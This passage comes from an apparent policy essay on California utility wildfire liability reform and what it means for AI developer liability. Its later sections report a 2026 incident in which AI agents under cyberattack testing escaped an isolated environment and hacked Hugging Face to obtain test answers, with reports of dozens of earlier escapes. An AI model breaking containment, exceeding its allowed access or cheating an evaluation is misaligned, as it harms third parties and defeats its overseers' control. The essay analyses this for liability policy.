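Edison has tried to settle with victims directly through its Wildfire Recovery Compensation Program, which began in late 2025 and lets people accept an offer instead of suing. Edison had offered more than $750 million by July 2026, according to Claims Journal's *California Utility Says It's Offered $750M in Program for Eaton Fire Victims* (2026). Quick offers are appealing because lawsuits against utilities take four years on average. Yet Dixon's *Why quick compensation hasn't replaced Eaton fire lawsuits* (2026) reported that only a fraction of the survivors had used the program by October.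 Some lawyers advise their clients not to apply to such programs. These lawyers may earn less if clients settle early, but they may also be right that the offers are low. In November 2026, survivors were still weighing their offers before the deadlines to accept or sue, according to Stone's *What Eaton Fire survivors need to know* (2026), which draws on interviews with more than two dozen of them.

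### SB 254 and the proposal to end strict liability

The legislature's first response to the Eaton Fire was SB 254, which took effect on September 19, 2025. It authorized a second account of up to $18 billion for fires that start on or after that date, which excludes the Eaton Fire. The account was meant to reassure lenders that there would be money for the next large fire even if Eaton claims emptied the original fund. It will expire unless the fund's administrator begins collecting money for it by the end of 2028.

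SB 254 also told the California Earthquake Authority to study longer-term solutions. Its April 2026 report estimated that a fund with a 75% chance of lasting 20 years would need $36 billion. If customers paid for all of it, the average surcharge would rise from $2.50 to about $11 a month. Even then, there would be a 10% chance of the fund running out within 11 years. The authority called this an excessive cost and turned to ways of reducing what utilities owe:

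- **End inverse condemnation for utility fires.** Victims would have to prove negligence. This would probably require voters to amend the state constitution.
- **Limit damages.** The state would abolish punitive damages against utilities and cap damages for emotional distress and similar harms. One version of this package, with a $150,000 cap, would reduce the size of the fund needed from $36 billion to $29 billion.
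- **Stop insurers from suing utilities.** An insurer that pays for a burned house can now demand the money from the utility that started the fire, a right called subrogation. Ending it would cut the cost of settlements by 35% to 40%.

The authority's main argument against strict liability is that utilities may owe tens of billions of dollars even if they followed every safety rule. Many other factors make a fire destructive, such as wind, flammable houses and slow evacuation, and a negligence rule would give them more weight. According to the report, this reform has limits because many victims already sue for negligence as well, and a utility found partly at fault could still have to pay all of the victims' economic losses.

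Consumer Watchdog's *Opposition to CEA Recommendations Limiting Wildfire Survivors' Rights* (2026) objected that the report placed no blame on the utilities, although their misconduct had caused many of the decade's major fires. This criticism seems partly fair. The report does propose ways to hold utilities accountable for safety, but its case for liability reform focuses on utilities that did everything right, and PG&E and SDG&E did not.

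Subrogation involves the most money. Utilities paid about $38 billion in compensation from 2017 to 2024, and 40% of it went to insurers (Dixon 2026, *Utilities Paid Approximately $38 Billion in Compensation Between 2017 and 2024*). Ending subrogation would shift roughly $15 billion in costs like these from electricity bills and utility shareholders to insurance companies and their policyholders. The authority sees some advantages. Insurance premiums vary with fire risk, so homeowners would have more reason to protect their houses, and high electricity rates are especially hard on poorer households. However, insurers are already leaving the riskiest parts of California, and ending subrogation would give them another reason to leave.

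In its own report, the CPUC suggested a broader "Catastrophe Fund". According to Nossaman's *Looking Ahead At California’s Shifting Wildfire Liability Landscape* (2026), local governments, city-owned utilities and possibly the state budget would contribute to it.

### The 2026 fight in the legislature

Governor Gavin Newsom took up several of these ideas in August 2026, in the last weeks of his final legislative session. He wanted to stop insurers from suing utilities, cap some claims, and make it harder to sue over emotional distress, but he did not try to end inverse condemnation. Under his proposal, a utility's chief executive would also lose their bonus after a fire that did more than $1 billion in damage, and shareholders could be fined up to $10 million for safety violations.

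The utilities supported the plan and almost everyone else with money at stake opposed it. Kuang and Sumagaysay (2026), in *Newsom makes last-minute push for California utilities to pay less for wildfires*, describe the opposition:

- Insurers ran advertisements against a "utility bailout". They said they would have to raise premiums if they could not recover their costs from the companies that started the fires.
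- Survivors feared that they would not receive full compensation for their trauma. Some of them rely on these awards to rebuild, because settlements often fall short of construction costs.
- Local governments wanted utilities to keep paying the full cost of replacing burned infrastructure.
- Lawyers for the victims objected to lower fees.

The utilities replied that customers ultimately pay when a utility is in financial trouble, because lenders charge risky companies more. Edison's chief executive, Pedro Pizarro, later warned that a "junk" credit rating would cost customers hundreds of millions of dollars, as Claims Journal's *Edison CEO Warns Wildfire Impasse Risks Higher Customer Bills* (2026) reported. The argument has some merit, since the CPUC lets utilities charge customers for the cost of borrowing. But the three companies were not close to bankruptcy, and their profits had risen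 in 2025.

Newsom could not find the votes. At the end of August he agreed with legislative leaders on a much narrower bill, SB 492. It would have:

- created a program to pay survivors of utility fires faster;
- added support for the Wildfire Fund;
- barred insurers from selling their claims against utilities to hedge funds and other investors;
- capped the fees of lawyers who handle insurers' claims;
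- banned executive bonuses at a utility whose equipment started a fire that damaged or destroyed more than 500 buildings.

The bill would have let insurers keep their right to sue, and it left out the limits Newsom wanted on victims' damages. Joy Chen, who leads a network of Los Angeles fire survivors, called the deal a win, according to ABC News' *California Legislature to vote on wildfire reforms* (2026). The chief executives of PG&E and Edison urged lawmakers to reject it because it did not solve the long-term problem. Newsom, who had negotiated the bill, called it progress but agreed with the utilities that it did too little.

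PG&E's and Edison's shares plunged on Monday, August 31. The next day the Assembly adjourned without a vote, and the shares rose by 6% and 8.9%, according to Claims Journal's *California Lawmakers Adjourn Without Voting on Wildfire Bill* (2026). Over the two days, PG&E lost about 15% of its value and Edison about 16%.

The shares rose when a bill to support the Wildfire Fund failed. Investors had probably expected something like Newsom's original plan, and sold when they saw how little of it the bill kept. The bill's failure reopened the possibility of a better deal. Assembly Speaker Robert Rivas promised to keep working on the issue, and Newsom had not ruled out a special session.

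In late October, there was still speculation that Newsom might call one or seek a deal in December, before he leaves office in January 2027 (Walters, 2026, *Despite lame duck status, Newsom could take a final shot*). Pizarro told investors that he expected the state to act eventually but that a delay into 2027 would be costly.

### Large claims without strict liability

Three utilities in states that require proof of fault have faced very large wildfire claims since 2020, which suggests that strict liability alone does not explain why wildfires ruin utilities.

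In 2023, a jury found that PacifiCorp, a utility owned by Berkshire Hathaway, had been grossly negligent in several of the fires that burned across Oregon over Labor Day weekend in 2020, and it awarded punitive damages. PacifiCorp appealed. It had estimated its wildfire losses at about $2.75 billion by the end of 2024, with many claims still unresolved. The California Earthquake Authority cites the case as evidence that a fault-based rule may not protect utilities from bankruptcy.

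The fire that destroyed the town of Lahaina, on Maui, killed 102 people in August 2023. Within days, Hawaiian Electric's credit rating had fallen to junk. The company agreed to pay $1.99 billion of a settlement of about $4 billion, with the state, the county and several other defendants paying the rest. Hawaiian Electric's portion was about half its parent company's value before the fire. In 2024, the parent warned investors of substantial doubt that it could stay in business, though it later raised enough money to avoid bankruptcy.

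**Xcel Energy.** The Marshall Fire destroyed more than 1,000 homes near Boulder, Colorado, in December 2021. Xcel denied that its equipment had caused the fire, but in 2025, just before trial, it agreed to settle for about $640 million, more than half of it covered by insurance. Xcel also acknowledged that its equipment appeared to have been involved in starting the largest wildfire in Texas history, in 2024, but denied negligence. Xcel, which is much larger than Hawaiian Electric, stayed financially healthy.

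The California cases vary just as much. SDG&E could absorb its share of the cost of the 2007 fires. Edison paid billions of dollars for fires in 2017 and 2018 and avoided bankruptcy. PG&E's potential liability exceeded the value of the company.

So the size of the loss relative to the company's resources seems to matter more than the liability rule. PG&E would probably have been in serious trouble under a negligence rule too. In 2020 it pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter over the Camp Fire, so it would have struggled to persuade a jury that it had been careful.

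These cases are few and not a random sample. The worst fires get the most attention, and lawyers search hardest for evidence of carelessness after them. Strict liability also has effects that these comparisons do not capture. It makes victims' cases easier to win, which raises the price of a settlement, and it makes investors worry about every possible fire instead of only those a utility could have prevented. If a jury found that Edison was not negligent in the Eaton Fire, strict liability would account for nearly all of what it owed. Switching to a negligence standard would therefore save utilities some money, perhaps a great deal after certain fires, but it would not have prevented the 2019 crisis.

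Even under a negligence rule, an AI developer could be ruined if its model contributed to a large enough disaster and a jury found it careless. Its victims might also receive less than PG&E's did. PG&E could not pay everything it owed, but it kept its monopoly, and its shares recovered. If an AI developer lost its customers after a disaster, its shares might be worth very little to the people it had harmed.

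## Whether liability made utilities safer

Liability is meant to prevent harm as well as compensate for it. A company that expects to pay for the fires it causes should spend money to avoid them, at least when prevention costs less than the damage. California's three large utilities have all faced the same rule since *Barham* in 1999 but have responded to it very differently.

### Two utilities under one rule

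After its 2007 fires, SDG&E adopted an internal directive declaring fires caused by its equipment unacceptable. It replaced wooden poles with steel ones, set up weather stations with cameras, and built an emergency operations center, according to the California Assembly Utilities and Energy Committee's *Improving the Utility-Caused Wildfire Recovery System for Survivors, Ratepayers, and Other Stakeholders* (2026). Over the next decade it spent about $1.7 billion on wildfire-related work. In 2008 it asked the CPUC for permission to cut power ahead of dangerous weather. The CPUC refused and did not allow the practice until 2012.

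PG&E did much less. In 2012 the CPUC ordered SDG&E and Edison to write fire prevention plans, but told PG&E only to make a good-faith effort to find out whether it needed one. PG&E decided it did not, and submitted a six-page summary. A former commissioner rated PG&E's obstructiveness at nine out of ten. PG&E and Edison both fought proposals to make utilities report every fire their equipment started and to map the most dangerous areas. Safety advocates had made both proposals in 2008, and the CPUC adopted them in 2014 and 2018.

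The two companies also differed in their use of reclosers, devices that automatically restore current after a fault. Reclosers prevent needless outages when a branch briefly touches a wire, but they can start a fire if the wire has fallen into dry grass. SDG&E and Edison had long disabled them during fire season, a low-cost precaution. PG&E had no such policy before 2017, when its reclosers may have contributed to a fire that killed three people.

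Strict liability was not enough to make a utility careful. It is harder to tell whether it helped. SDG&E changed after facing billions of dollars in claims, but its fires had also killed two people and destroyed many homes, which might have changed its behavior under any liability rule. PG&E also had a harder job, with about seven times as many miles of line in high fire-threat districts as SDG&E.

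### Why PG&E did not respond sooner

One of several explanations from Joseph's case study and the experts he interviewed is that utilities take catastrophic fires seriously only after causing one. Stanford scholar Michael Wara sees this pattern across the country. For example, before its equipment started the Lahaina fire, Hawaiian Electric had judged its territory less prone to catastrophic fires than California and decided against preemptive power cuts.

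The timing fits, but PG&E had disasters of its own before 2017. One of its gas pipelines exploded in 2010, killing several people and leading to six felony convictions for the company. PG&E then improved safety in its gas division. After the Camp Fire, a prosecutor concluded that "a nearly identical dynamic" had existed in the division that ran its transmission lines, where workers felt pressure to cut operating and inspection costs.

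In 2015 a tree touched a PG&E line and started the Butte Fire, which killed two people and damaged or destroyed 965 structures. The CPUC issued citations totaling $8.3 million. The legislature responded in 2016 with a law requiring wildfire mitigation plans, but the utilities completed the first ones only in 2019, after the Camp Fire. PG&E seems to have changed course only after a disaster threatened its survival, or came close to doing so.

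Another explanation is that PG&E could keep whatever it saved on maintenance, which Joseph's experts considered a main reason for its underspending. But SDG&E operated under the same rule, so the rule alone cannot explain why the two companies behaved differently.

Slow rulings on fault probably mattered too. Strict liability puts little pressure on shareholders if they expect customers to pay. The CPUC did not refuse SDG&E's request until November 2017, a month after the wine country fires in PG&E's territory. PG&E had therefore made years of maintenance decisions without knowing who would pay for a large fire. SDG&E caused part of the delay by not applying until 2015.

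Finally, managers may have left by the time a rare disaster happens. Suppose neglected maintenance creates a 2% chance of a catastrophic fire each year. An executive who stays for five years has about a 90% chance of leaving before the fire, and can earn bonuses for keeping costs low. Wara suggested paying part of executives' compensation only after ten years or more, so that they would lose it if a disaster happened before then.

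Criminal fines did little to change this calculation. A court fined PG&E $3.5 million for the Camp Fire, because the law capped the fine. PG&E's settlements for the 2017 and 2018 fires were about 7,000 times as large. The CPUC can impose bigger penalties, up to $1.9 billion in PG&E's case, but even that was less than a tenth of the settlements. Joseph's experts thought liability had influenced utilities much more than penalties had.

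### Mitigation plans and safety certification

After the 2017 and 2018 fires, California relied less on the threat of liability for fire damage. Each utility's mitigation plan must now state what could cause a fire, what the utility will do about each danger, and how much work it will complete. The Office of Energy Infrastructure Safety checks the results through field inspections and audits of tree trimming. The utility also reports on its own compliance and hires an independent evaluator from a list the office approves.

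The safety certification adds conditions on how the company is run. For example, the utility must agree to act on an assessment of its safety culture, which includes a survey of its workers. It must also show that it is carrying out its current plan. According to the Office of Energy Infrastructure Safety's *SB 254 Resiliency Study Submission to the California Earthquake Authority* (2026), the office judges this by what the utility does, not by whether fires occur. This is sensible because luck also affects whether a utility has fires, and a careless one can go years without any, but it works only if the office knows what the utility has done.

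The California State Auditor's *Electrical System Safety* (2022) found that the office often did not know in time whether a utility had carried out its plan. The office had certified all three large utilities for 2020 despite finding "serious deficiencies" in each of their plans. The law did not let it deny a certification on the grounds that a utility had failed to carry out an earlier plan, and the final review of a year's work came after the certification had expired. The office did not publish its finding that PG&E had failed to substantially comply with its 2020 plan until February 2023.

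PG&E did some of its work in the wrong places. A court-appointed monitor found that the company had done most of its extra tree clearing in 2019 in the less risky parts of its high-threat areas. In 2021 PG&E planned to strengthen 180 miles of line and promised that 80% of the work would be in high-risk areas or two other priority categories. By November it had finished 168 miles, but only 36.5 of them were in high-risk areas.

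The California State Auditor also criticized the CPUC. Its staff had been able to fine utilities for safety violations since 2014, but by November 2021 they had not issued any fines for violations found in audits. One audit in 2020 found about 2,400 violations of pole inspection rules, similar to those for which the CPUC had fined a utility $2.5 million after an incident investigation. Small fines can deter violations if regulators issue them quickly and often, but the CPUC issued them only after something had gone wrong.

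Caroline Thomas Jacobs, the office's director, defended the approvals by arguing that modeling wildfire risk was a new field and that the office would have had to reject plans for years if it had insisted on a standard nobody could yet meet. The state could not hold a utility to its promises without an approved plan. She also said that the legislature had designed the certification to encourage future investment, and that using it to punish past failures could raise utilities' borrowing costs. The office had other ways to deal with those failures, and the CPUC had used one of the office's audits to place PG&E under closer oversight.

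Her argument is fairly convincing for the first year, when the alternative was no plan. It is weaker as a reason never to consider past performance. The auditor recommended requiring a utility to show that it had substantially carried out its most recently reviewed plan before receiving a new certification. The legislature had not acted on this by October 2022, according to the California State Auditor's *Report 2021-117 Recommendation Responses*. The CPUC reports that the state's investor-owned utilities have all held certifications continuously since July 2019.

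The rules on executive pay have also had a limited effect on what executives earn. In 2025 safety determined 7.3% to 8.1% of the total compensation of Edison's executive officers, and 9.5% to 11.1% at SDG&E. Only PG&E ties long-term bonuses to safety, which the state required after the company's bankruptcy. The Office of Energy Infrastructure Safety wants stronger requirements, and the California Earthquake Authority has suggested a legal minimum. Still, SDG&E's record suggests that a company can take fire seriously without tying much of its executives' pay to safety.

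### What the ignition figures show

If these changes worked, power lines should be starting fewer fires. The California State Auditor compiled the following figures, which mostly cover areas where state firefighters respond.

| Year | Fires caused by electrical power | Share of all fires | Acres burned by these fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 270 | 10% | 3,000 |
| 2017 | 408 | 12% | 250,000 |
| 2018 | 297 | 8% | 247,000 |
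| 2019 | 304 | 10% | 84,000 |
| 2020 | 335 | 10% | 59,000 |

The number of fires did not fall in the first two years of mitigation plans. The area burned varied far more, because a few fires in strong wind account for most of it, so a year with little area burned is weak evidence that utilities have become safer. The share of the state's wildfires started by electrical equipment fell from about 9% in 2012–2021 to about 6% in 2022–2024, but the CPUC warns that weather strongly influences these numbers. The share can also fall because other causes start more fires.

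The best evidence comes from Warner, Callaway and Fowlie (2025), in *Dynamic Grid Management Technologies Reduce Wildfire Adaptation Costs*. They used PG&E's record from 2015 to 2019 to estimate how likely each of 767 circuits was to start a fire on a given day without new precautions. They then compared days and circuits with similar risk but different precautions. PG&E had targeted its tree clearing poorly, so many risky circuits did not get the extra clearing and could serve as a comparison group.

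The most effective measure tested, and one of the cheapest, was to make PG&E's existing protective devices more sensitive on dangerous days, so that they cut the current faster when something touched a line. These "fast-trip" settings reduced a circuit's chance of starting a fire on a high-risk day by 82%, with a 95% confidence interval of 67% to 90%. Extra tree clearing reduced that chance by 48%, but with a much wider interval of 3% to 73%. Without any of PG&E's measures, vegetation touching its lines in high-threat areas would have started about 4.5 times as many fires in 2022 and 2023.

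This is strong evidence that PG&E's equipment became safer, with two limits. The estimate for fast-trip settings relies on comparing years before and after PG&E introduced them, so other changes in that period could account for part of the drop. The study also covers only vegetation touching local distribution lines, which leaves out failures on transmission lines, such as the broken hook that started the Camp Fire.

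PG&E began most of its wildfire safety work after its bankruptcy, when it also had a new regulator, a mandatory mitigation plan and a court-appointed monitor. Any of these, rather than liability, could have caused the change. Fast-trip settings are some evidence that liability mattered, because they require little new equipment and so earn shareholders little profit. PG&E must have had some other reason to adopt them, and fear of another $30 billion in claims is a plausible one. A better test would compare California's utilities with similar ones in states that require proof of fault, though this would be difficult because several of those states have also adopted mitigation plans.

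### Too much spending, or the wrong kind

Before 2017, people complained that utilities spent too little on safety, but now many think they spend too much. The three companies spend about $9 billion a year on reducing wildfire risk, almost double what they spent in 2020, according to Warner and colleagues. The CPUC partly blames strict liability. In its view, a utility that may owe billions even when it has been prudent will try to prevent every fire, whatever the cost to customers.

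Much of the argument is about burying power lines, which the CPUC estimates costs $2.3 million to $5.6 million per mile. Burying a line nearly eliminates its fire risk. It is also a capital investment, on which shareholders normally earn a return. Warner and colleagues estimate that fast-trip settings and preemptive power cuts could reduce risk as much as PG&E's plan to bury 10,000 miles of line, for about $30 billion less, even counting the cost of the extra outages. The capital-intensive option is not always wasteful, though, since they also found burying lines more cost-effective than extra tree clearing.

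SDG&E, the model of early caution, faces the same criticism. The consulting firm Synapse reviewed the utility's spending proposal on behalf of TURN, a consumer group. Its *Analysis of San Diego Gas and Electric Wildfire Mitigation Expenditures* concludes that using more insulated wire and burying fewer lines would achieve 78% of the risk reduction for 35% of the cost. TURN's purpose is to keep rates down, but an Edison study also favored insulated wire, finding that it reduced about four times as much risk per dollar as burying lines.

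Liability gives a utility a reason to prevent fires, but the profit rule influences which method it chooses, and customers pay for most of the prevention. California has also never defined how much risk is acceptable. The California Earthquake Authority has proposed that the CPUC set such a standard to establish when further spending is no longer justified.

### Hypotheses for AI developers

Three utilities in one state cannot show how AI developers would behave, but their record suggests some things to watch for.

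An AI developer might not become more careful just because a competitor has paid for a disaster. PG&E knew about SDG&E's fires and the liability rule, and still resisted basic precautions for a decade. Several AI companies added safeguards against biological misuse before such misuse was known to have caused a disaster, which is some evidence that developers would act sooner. It is less clear that they would keep expensive safeguards if competitors dropped theirs.

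Slow rulings could weaken the incentive from liability even more for AI than for electricity. Developers replace their models often, so a ruling ten years after an incident would concern a model that hardly anyone still used and decisions by executives who had probably left. A quick public investigation might change behavior more than a large, late damages award. Delaying part of executives' pay for many years, as Wara suggested for utilities, might also help.

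If governments start approving developers' safety plans, they may run into the problem the State Auditor found. A regulator can approve a good plan without knowing whether the company carried out the last one. Checking before each approval would slow down a company that releases several models a year, so the regulator would probably need continuous access to the developer's records.

Experts told Joseph that the regulator, the Office of Energy Infrastructure Safety, would be highly averse to denying a certification because the utility's borrowing costs would rise and customers would end up paying. They said utilities still feared a denial and worked hard to avoid one, so the threat had some value. Joseph suggests that a similar problem could arise if governments and businesses came to depend on AI systems.

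How serious this would be depends on what the regulator refuses. Rejecting a new model leaves customers with the one they already use, which is a much smaller loss than a utility's financial collapse. Withdrawing a model that hospitals and government agencies rely on would be harder, even with competitors available, because switching takes time. A regulator whose only penalty is that drastic will rarely use it. Modest fines for each broken commitment would be a more credible threat, provided the regulator imposed them.

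SDG&E showed that its precautions were feasible by taking them voluntarily, and regulators later asked PG&E to explain why its own practices differed. The most careful AI developer could set a standard for the others in the same way. But SDG&E could ask to recover the cost of its precautions from customers who had no other supplier, while an AI developer that took precautions first would risk losing customers until the regulator required its competitors to do the same.

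## Negligence, strict liability and the law for AI developers

Inverse condemnation is unlikely to apply to AI developers, so someone harmed through a model would have to rely on tort law, the rules, mostly made by judges, about when one party must compensate another for an injury. Each state has its own tort law, and courts have decided few cases about general-purpose AI. Tort law still applies to AI by default because it covers any risky activity that a legislature has not exempted.

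### Three ways to sue a developer

Suppose a criminal uses an AI model to write a program that attacks a factory. The program wrecks several machines by overheating them, burns a worker, and closes the factory for a month. A trucking company that carries the factory's goods loses $2 million in business. Nobody can find the criminal, so the victims sue the developer.

Victims would probably start with negligence. Each would have to prove that the developer owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused a kind of harm the law compensates.

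The worker and the factory owner should have little trouble establishing a duty of care. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that everyone owes a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure other people, including strangers, or damage their property. The trucking company would probably lose at this step, because courts usually recognize no duty to protect strangers from purely financial losses. This leaves a large gap for cyberattacks, which can cause large financial losses without physical damage.

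To show a breach, the victims would have to name something the developer should have done, such as blocking requests for help with attacking industrial equipment. Courts treat breaking a safety law as strong evidence of carelessness and give similar weight to ignoring a practice that most of the industry follows. Obeying the law helps a defendant but usually does not prove that it was careful enough.

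Causation may be the hardest part to prove. The victims would have to show that the attack would not have happened if the developer had been careful, which is difficult if another company's model would have helped the criminal just as much. They might not know that he used AI. A court might also decide that the criminal's choice, not the developer's carelessness, was the legal cause. Courts now tend to ask whether the misuse was foreseeable, and developers have publicly warned about this kind of misuse for years. But some courts have protected gun manufacturers even from claims over foreseeable shootings, because they thought such lawsuits would be bad for society.

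Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June 2026. The ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* reports that the complaint includes claims for negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, and that it mentions the accused gunman in a mass shooting at Florida State University, who allegedly used ChatGPT.

The factory's victims could also sue under products liability, where they would have to prove that the model was defective and that the defect caused the harm. Liability is strict when a single item is made incorrectly, but complaints about an AI model will mostly concern its design. Since 1998, an influential guide for judges has recommended weighing a design's risks against its usefulness, which is much closer to negligence, as Dean Ball notes in Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*.

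Before applying products liability to a model, a court would have to accept that the model is a product. Van der Merwe and his co-authors wrote in 2024 that software usually did not count as a product unless it was part of a physical object. That may be changing. In 2025 a federal judge let a wrongful-death lawsuit that included a products liability claim proceed against the chatbot company Character.AI (AI Frontiers, *We're Not Ready for AI Liability*, 2025). Even if models are products, the doctrine was designed for things a company sells. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan lists several activities it covers poorly, including how a developer stores a model and uses it internally.

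The victims' last option is the rule that anyone who carries on an abnormally dangerous activity, such as storing explosives in a city, is strictly liable for the harm it causes. Courts consider how large the danger is, whether reasonable care can reduce it, and how valuable and how common the activity is. Being common would probably count against treating power lines as abnormally dangerous, since they run along most streets. Training frontier models might qualify more easily because only a few companies do it, but courts are reluctant to extend the rule to new activities.

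Courts also rarely apply this rule to a dangerous object after the defendant has sold it or given up control of it. A developer arguably keeps control of a model it runs on its own servers, but gives up control when it publishes the model file. If courts reasoned this way, a developer could reduce its liability by publishing the model file, which would make the model impossible to withdraw.

### Who pays for the attack on Hugging Face?

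These rules can be applied to a real accident from July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, and had turned off some of the usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. According to OpenAI (2026), the models were supposed to stay inside an isolated test environment. But they found a way onto the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to get the answers to the test.

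The Record reported that Hugging Face said the intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several login credentials, but that it had found no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets. A second company, Modal Labs, said OpenAI's agent had also gained access there (Fortune, 2026).

Causation is much simpler here than in the factory example, because no criminal intervened. There is also a good argument that OpenAI was careless. Two years earlier, van der Merwe and his co-authors had imagined a related accident, in which researchers ask a model to write a computer worm and the worm escapes the test environment through a flaw in the containment. They thought it plausible that the developer would be liable for negligence.

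OpenAI's monitoring is in dispute. In its July account, OpenAI said its own security team discovered the activity. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* states that, according to OpenAI itself, the company learned only days later, from Hugging Face, that it had lost control. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI had ignored or missed earlier signs of agents escaping. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of agents in testing more than 80 times. If the allegations are right, the case resembles the Witch Fire, when SDG&E left a power line switched on after it had faulted three times.

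Hugging Face had to investigate the attack, repair its systems and reassure its customers, but the attack caused no known injury or physical damage. A negligence claim could therefore fail on duty, even with strong evidence of carelessness. Products liability fits badly because OpenAI was running an internal test. The rule for abnormally dangerous activities fits better because OpenAI controlled the models, but it also mainly covers physical harm. Hugging Face could sue under anti-hacking laws, but some of them require proof of intent, a standard written for human criminals, as the law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing.

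Hugging Face might therefore have to bear much of its own loss. In its account, OpenAI describes helping with the investigation and giving Hugging Face special access to its models for defense, but does not mention compensation. If the same agents had shut down a hospital and a patient had died, the family would have had a much stronger claim, even though OpenAI would have been no more careless.

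The lawsuits so far have come from others. A public interest law group sued OpenAI in September (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The group argues that OpenAI knew its agents were running without proper safeguards (Law360, *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*). OpenAI called the case meritless (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

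California's attorney general followed on November 16, accusing OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and of misleading the public about its testing. The state wants a court order to stop the harm, the surrender of improper gains, and fines of $2,500 per violation, which would not compensate Hugging Face. If a court counted one violation for each of the 80 or so incidents, the fines would total about $200,000. The total would be far larger if it counted every user who was misled.

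OpenAI replied that the state had singled it out for a problem that every major AI company faces. That argument could help OpenAI if its precautions were normal for the industry, but following normal practice is not a complete defense in tort law. The CPUC did not accept it as a complete defense from SDG&E either.

### A precaution worth $60 million

Liability also affects what a developer does before anything goes wrong. Suppose $50 million of extra safety testing would cut the chance of a $10 billion disaster from 1% to 0.4%. The expected harm would fall from $100 million to $40 million. That $60 million reduction is more than the testing costs, so the testing is worth doing.

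The table shows what the developer should expect to pay under each rule.

| Liability rule | Without the testing | With the testing | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $100 million | $50 million + $40 million = $90 million | Test |
| Negligence, and the court can tell that skipping the tests was careless | $100 million | $50 million | Test |
| Negligence, and the court cannot tell | $0 | $50 million | Skip the tests |

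Under strict liability, the developer pays for the disaster no matter what it did, so it has reason to take any precaution that saves more than it costs. Under negligence, it pays only if the victims persuade a court that it should have run the tests it skipped. If the developer thinks the victims have less than a 50% chance of succeeding, it saves money by skipping the tests.

That chance could easily be low, because the victims would have to show that a particular kind of testing reduces a very small risk by a particular amount. This is hard even for power lines. Warner and colleagues could estimate the effect of PG&E's fast-trip settings only because they had years of detailed fire records, and nobody has comparable records of AI disasters. Under strict liability, the developer makes the estimate. It may also get it wrong, but it at least knows its own model and does not have to convince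 a jury.

The example assumes the developer can pay $10 billion. Suppose it has only $6 billion. Under strict liability, skipping the tests costs it $60 million in expected damages, and doing them costs $74 million ($50 million plus 0.4% of $6 billion), so it skips them. Under negligence with a competent court, skipping still costs $60 million, but testing costs only $50 million because a careful developer owes no damages. So negligence can work better than strict liability for a company that a disaster would bankrupt, provided courts can recognize good precautions.

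It also assumes that managers act on such calculations. PG&E was strictly liable for years and still did not disable its reclosers during fire season, even though doing so would have cost it very little.

### Ramakrishnan's defense of negligence

Much of the legal writing on AI has favored replacing negligence. Ramakrishnan defends negligence, with some changes, because a single AI model can write software, answer medical questions and act as an agent, and a general duty of reasonable care can cover all of these.

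He also argues that negligence takes better account of benefits to people other than the developer. For example, suppose a feature earns a developer $80 million, is worth $300 million to society as a whole, and causes $100 million in expected harm. Under strict liability, the developer would lose $20 million by offering the feature and would probably withdraw it, although society would be worse off without it. Under negligence, a court could find that offering it was reasonable.

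Ramakrishnan proposes two changes to the law that would both help Hugging Face. The first would extend a developer's duty to financial and emotional harm when its model behaves much as a serious human wrongdoer would. The second, a "malfunction doctrine", would let a victim take the case to a jury without further proof of what the developer did wrong if the model does something like a crime or clearly fails to be as safe as people could legitimately expect.

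These changes would help the victims in the factory example less. A model that helps a criminal write a program may have worked as designed, so the victims would still need to prove which safeguard was missing. *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* expresses doubt that judges have the technical knowledge to decide such questions well, but it calls for Congress to set the rules and does not support strict liability either.

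The wildfire record supports a negligence standard where rules are clear and records are good. After the 2007 fires, the CPUC could identify exactly what SDG&E had done wrong. For example, two wires were closer together than the rules allowed. Deciding whether a utility should have buried or insulated a line is much harder, and specialists disagree about this even with years of data. Judging most precautions for frontier AI is closer to this harder kind of decision. The malfunction doctrine would help by making a negligence case easier to start, somewhat as California makes a utility defend its conduct once someone raises serious doubt about it.

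### Weil's case for strict liability and punitive damages

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, wants courts or legislatures to treat the development of advanced AI as abnormally dangerous, which would make it subject to strict liability. His main concern is that nobody yet knows how to make very capable systems reliably safe, so a developer could take every precaution a court would expect and still create a large risk. The developer would owe nothing under negligence if harm resulted, whereas strict liability would give it a reason to look for better precautions or wait.

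Weil recognizes that this fails for disasters too large for any company to pay for. He proposes adding punitive damages in smaller cases that could have gone much worse. Suppose running a model carries a 1% chance of a $20 million accident and a one-in-a-million chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The catastrophe adds $1 million of expected harm that the developer would otherwise ignore. Charging the developer an extra $100 million whenever the smaller accident happens would make up for this, because 1% of $100 million is $1 million.

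The $100 million in this example is five times the compensation. If the chance of catastrophe were one in 10,000, the extra damages would have to be $10 billion, or 500 times the compensation. The U.S. Supreme Court has said that punitive damages of ten times the compensation or more will rarely be constitutional, although courts may also consider the harm that could have occurred. Judges would have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened, which is at least as hard as judging a precaution. Current law generally reserves punitive damages for conduct much worse than carelessness, so Weil's proposal would probably need legislation.

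PG&E's history gives some support to acting on smaller disasters. The company received only minor penalties for the Butte Fire, and three years later it caused the Camp Fire. A very large award between the two fires might have frightened its managers into changing course. But PG&E also had to compensate the Butte Fire's victims under strict liability, and that was not enough to make the company change. Strict liability has a better record of getting victims paid, because they do not have to prove carelessness, but PG&E's victims still did not receive their full awards.

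The wildfire comparison supports strict liability more strongly when an AI system causes harm on its own, as at Hugging Face, than when a criminal misuses it. A fallen wire and an escaped agent are both under the company's control. In misuse cases, strict liability would also make the developer pay for a stranger's decisions, and it would be harder to determine how much of the harm the model caused. Lawmakers could apply strict liability when an AI system causes harm on its own and negligence when a criminal misuses it.

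### Ball's alternatives to lawsuits

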